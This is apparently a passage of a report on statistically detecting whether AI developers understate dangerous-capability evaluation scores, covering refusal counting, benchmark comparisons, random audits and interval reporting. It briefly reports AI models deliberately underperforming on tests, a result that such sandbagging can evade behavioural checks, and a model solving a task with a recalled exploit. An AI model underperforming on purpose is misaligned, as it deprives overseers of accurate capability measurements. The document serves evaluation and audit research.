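Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. There is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance, and new tools or further training may let it succeed at tasks it has failed. A model may also underperform of its own accord, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that no test of behaviour alone can expose an exact imitation of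 a weaker model. Developers accept the general point that tests can understate capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its dangerous-capability results, including those of outside partners, as a lower bound.

Small weaknesses in an outsider's method can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test setup, such as tools, reasoning and choice of model. If each aspect retains 95% of the model's capability and their effects multiply, 63% is left, or 39% if each retains 90%. They caution that in practice the aspects interact and one can make up for another.

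A better reference score may not need far more testing. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that only estimates of average performance need large samples. To find the most a model can do, testers can take a few tasks and step in whenever a refusal or a software failure stops the model, which would be impractical for hundreds of tasks. An outsider could use this approach to estimate how much both parties miss. If intensive work on 20 randomly chosen items got the model to solve three that it had failed in both parties' tests, its score could rise by about 15 points, though the 95% Wilson interval would be wide, at 5 to 36 points.

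How hard the testers should try depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should Be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, criticize evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without defining it. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart offer a workable standard that evaluators have to outperform the people who might misuse the model. The reference score should then be what the best plausible attacker could achieve. That is still hard to determine for attackers who work for governments, because their abilities are secret.

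Reference scores can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to historical vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. A developer that disallowed such solutions would report a lower score than an outside tester that allowed them, even with no bias in its reporting.

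### A worked case: refusals

GPT-6 Astra's biology results show how widely scores can vary depending only on how refusals are counted. For each of four tests, OpenAI gives a lower score that counts refusals as failures and a higher score that counts them as successes. OpenAI treats the higher score as a conservative upper bound.

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
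|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold lies inside the range. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores are consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. The range would be just as wide with ten times as many questions and the same share of refusals. A tester could assume that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, which gives 38 ÷ 44, or 86%. But the refused questions may be harder, and the tester can't tell from the scores whether they are.

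OpenAI used the higher figure and counted the threshold as crossed. A company that wanted to look safe could have published only the 63% figure. OpenAI's choice is some evidence of good faith, but not much, because two of the other three tests were over their thresholds anyway.

SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version of the same model and got 57.8%, excluding refused questions. OpenAI's lower score is 2.0 points below that, and its higher score is 5.3 points above. Applying SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's figures gives about 60.2%, which is 2.4 points above SecureBio's result. Under the approximation used earlier for repeated runs, the standard deviation of chance gaps on these 322 questions is about 2.7 points, so the two results agree well. A tester who didn't check the scoring rule could have reported a difference in either direction.

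### Danger tests against advertised benchmarks

Many honest causes of a shortfall affect everything a developer tests, so comparing two kinds of test can remove their effect. For each release, the developer and an outsider both score one dangerous-capability test and one benchmark that the company advertises. The gap on each is the developer's score minus the outsider's, and the tester subtracts the benchmark gap from the dangerous-capability gap. A developer with poor tools might have a gap of −7 on both, a difference of zero. One that understates only its dangerous-capability scores might have gaps of −7 and +1, a difference of −8. The subtraction also removes the effect of an outsider who is weak at everything.

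Taking the difference between two gaps adds noise. If each gap has a variance of 125, as for 200-item tests with a 10-point elicitation spread, and the gaps are independent, their difference has a variance of 250. Detecting a 5-point bias then takes 6.18 × 250 ÷ 25, or about 62 matched sets, twice the 31 pairs needed for the simple comparison.

The tester needs fewer sets if scores from the same report are correlated than if they are independent, because the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. This is the same correlation that made extra scores from one report nearly worthless. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls to 125 and the requirement to 31 sets, which seven releases with five sets each would supply. This assumes that the shared error is the same for both kinds of test. If half of it affects only one kind, as when refusals lower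 only the danger scores, the tester needs about 22 releases.

Comparisons by Epoch AI and the SPAR project already provide some of the data on advertised scores. In the SPAR data, developers' scores averaged 5 points above outsiders'. A developer whose advertised scores were 5 points too high, but whose danger scores matched the outsider's exactly, would show a difference of −5. The tester might then mistake inflated advertised scores for understated danger scores, and should therefore publish both averages as well as the difference.

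A harder objection is that effort may differ between the two kinds of test for honest reasons. Engineers may spend months improving a result on a coding benchmark that customers will see, while a small team runs the biology tests in the last weeks before a launch. According to the paper on open-world evaluations, benchmarks also resemble the tasks that suit current reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success. Models may therefore do unusually well on the benchmarks their developers care about most. Effort can also differ the other way, which would hide shading. Anthropic, for example, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet many more attempts on cyber tests than on software problems.

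Suppose the average difference is −8 points and honest differences in effort could explain up to 5 of them. Shading then accounts for between 3 and 8 points. Detecting an 8-point difference takes 25 independent matched sets, but detecting the 3 points that effort can't explain takes 172. If effort could explain all 8 points, the design couldn't distinguish shading from weak testing at any sample size.

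It is also debatable whether such a difference in effort is innocent. A company may give its danger tests a small budget because nobody there gains from a high score. The incentive would then lower the scores without anyone deciding to lower them. Scores alone can't show whether this happened, so records of staff hours, computing budgets and discarded runs would be better evidence.

A closer comparison would keep the subject the same and change only the incentive. OpenAI has two levels of biology tests for GPT-6 Astra. It accepts that the model has reached the lower level, High, so low scores on those tests would do little for the company. It concluded that the model has not reached the upper level, Critical, so low scores still matter there. If the same team understated scores only where low scores helped OpenAI, the gaps would be more negative on the Critical tests. But three of the four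 Critical tests rely on unpublished laboratory data, so an outsider would need OpenAI's help to run them. Some also use scales other than percentages.

### Re-testing releases chosen by lot

*The novelty exposed*, a 2026 audit of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), shows that comparable scores are rare. In 22 reports, the developers took some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. Readers can't tell whether a difference between copied scores and the developers' own comes from the models, the test methods or both. In eight reports, the developers reran the rival models under one setup. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

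*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that outside auditors test each model with a standard testing setup, or harness, and also with the developer's own harness if the developer wants it used. The auditors would publish both scores at launch. Comparing them with the developer's published score can help separate weak testing from bias. Suppose the developer publishes 50, the auditor gets 51 with the developer's harness, and a strong standard harness gives 62. The developer's harness then accounts for 11 of the 12 missing points. If the auditor had instead got 61 with the developer's harness, the published score would be 11 points below what that harness produces, which is far harder to explain as honest but weak testing.

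The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's own method and may include replication, from robustness assessments, which apply different methods. A bias test needs both, because replication alone can't reveal a poor harness, and using only a different method can't show whether the harness caused any difference in results.

Choosing the releases at random, after publication, stops testers from picking suspicious cases and developers from preparing only the models they expect outsiders to check. Suppose developers publish 30 reports a year and bias the scores in three of them by 5 points. An auditor who re-tests 12 at random has an 80% chance of including at least one of the three. If the auditor runs the same 200 items in the same harness, they need about seven scores from each release to detect a 5-point bias with 80% power, after a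 Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. The auditor then has about a 70% chance overall of detecting at least one biased report.

Running seven tests in two harnesses on each of 12 releases would cost about $59,000, based on the Harbor project's price of roughly $350 for each combination of model, harness and benchmark. Tests with human participants would cost much more. Access is the bigger obstacle, because the auditor needs the private test items and the exact version of the model that the developer tested, often without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues consider deep, secure access to non-public information part of a rigorous audit. Their proposed levels of assurance range from time-limited audits to continuous checking that could withstand deception.

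The lottery also has to include every developer. If developers can decline, the results describe only the volunteers, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer. The auditor's independence also matters, so the LessWrong post suggests using nonprofits that have no company representatives on their boards and that get money from companies, governments and donors without depending on any one of them.

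### Writing the analysis down first

A tester who has already seen a 12-point shortfall can determine the verdict by choosing how many points to allow for honest differences. If the allowance is 10 points, the developer has biased its scores by at least 2 points, sampling error aside, but if it is 15, the developer may have done nothing wrong. The tester should therefore set the allowance before seeing any gaps, along with the releases, the harness, the treatment of refusals and the rule for extreme values. Leaving out one model can turn an insignificant result into a significant one, as the eight GPQA comparisons showed.

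Gringras and Salahshoor publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan for their audit of academic papers, then reported that the data supported two of their predictions but not a third. They also decided in advance not to name any paper as a bad example. Registering a plan costs little money, but it is inconvenient when something unexpected happens, such as a developer replacing a test halfway through. The tester can still analyse the change, provided that the report says the analysis was decided on later.

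Registration prevents a tester from shopping for a result. It does nothing to make the chosen allowance correct.

### What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose there are 1,000 cases like the one under test, and the developer has shaded its scores in 200 of them. A test with 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate flags 60 of the 200 shaded cases and 40 of the 800 honest ones. Of these 100 positive results, 60 are correct, so a positive result raises the probability of shading from 20% to 60%. The 900 negative results include the 140 shaded cases that the test missed, so a negative result lowers the probability only to about 16%.

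| Case | Probability beforehand | Power | False-positive rate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| More data | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Trusting tester | 5% | 30% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Suspicious tester | 50% | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| Tester ignores correlation | 20% | 63% | 24% | 40% | 11% |

In the last row, the tester has three reports with ten scores each and a correlation of 0.5, but treats all 30 gaps as independent. The test then detects more shading, but it also flags so many honest developers that a positive result is still more likely wrong than right. Nobody knows the right prior probability of shading, so a fair tester would show the results for several.

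These figures all assume that honest developers have no average shortfall. Suppose instead that 200 of the 1,000 cases involve shading, 300 involve honest testing weak enough to lower scores by the same amount, and 500 involve neither. With 30% power, the test flags 60 shaded cases, 90 weak ones and 25 of the rest, so a positive result means a 34% chance of shading. With perfect power, it flags 200, 300 and 25, and the chance rises only to 38%. More data makes a negative result more useful, because the chance of shading after one falls from 17% to zero. A large enough comparison could therefore rule out shading of the tested size, but a positive result would not show whether the cause was shading or weak testing.

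### Why the verdict needs an interval

A verdict of "significant" or "not significant" doesn't show how large the shortfall could be. Suppose two comparisons, one for each of two developers, have the same average shortfall of 2 points, and the gaps within pairs have a standard deviation of 11.2 points in both. With 31 pairs, the result is not significant, and the 95% interval for the shortfall runs from −1.9 to 5.9 points. With 194 pairs, the result is significant, and the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The developer with 31 pairs gets the better verdict, although its shortfall could still be 5 points, which the larger comparison practically rules out for the other developer.

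Schimmack's advice to estimate the size of a bias as well as test for it therefore applies here too. The tester should report one interval for the shortfall, which matters for decisions about safeguards, and another for shading, after the allowance for honest differences. Each interval also gives the test result, which is significant if the interval excludes zero. If the allowance is 0 to 5 points, the 194 pairs give an interval of −4.3 to 3.3 points for shading, so the significant shortfall is no evidence of misconduct.

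A narrow interval can still mislead if an assumption behind it is wrong. Suppose the comparison with an outsider implies at least 8 points of shading, and a comparison of danger tests with advertised benchmarks, on different releases, implies at most 3. Each limit has a standard error of 2 points. The lower limit is above the upper one, because of bad luck or, more probably, a faulty assumption. Yet moving the lower limit down and the upper limit up by 1.64 standard errors gives an interval of 4.7 to 6.3, which looks far more precise than either comparison. Stoye's method for such conflicts adds a second interval around a weighted average of the two limits, here 2.7 to 8.3, and reports every value that either interval covers. The wider result is safer, but the tester still has to find out which assumption failed.
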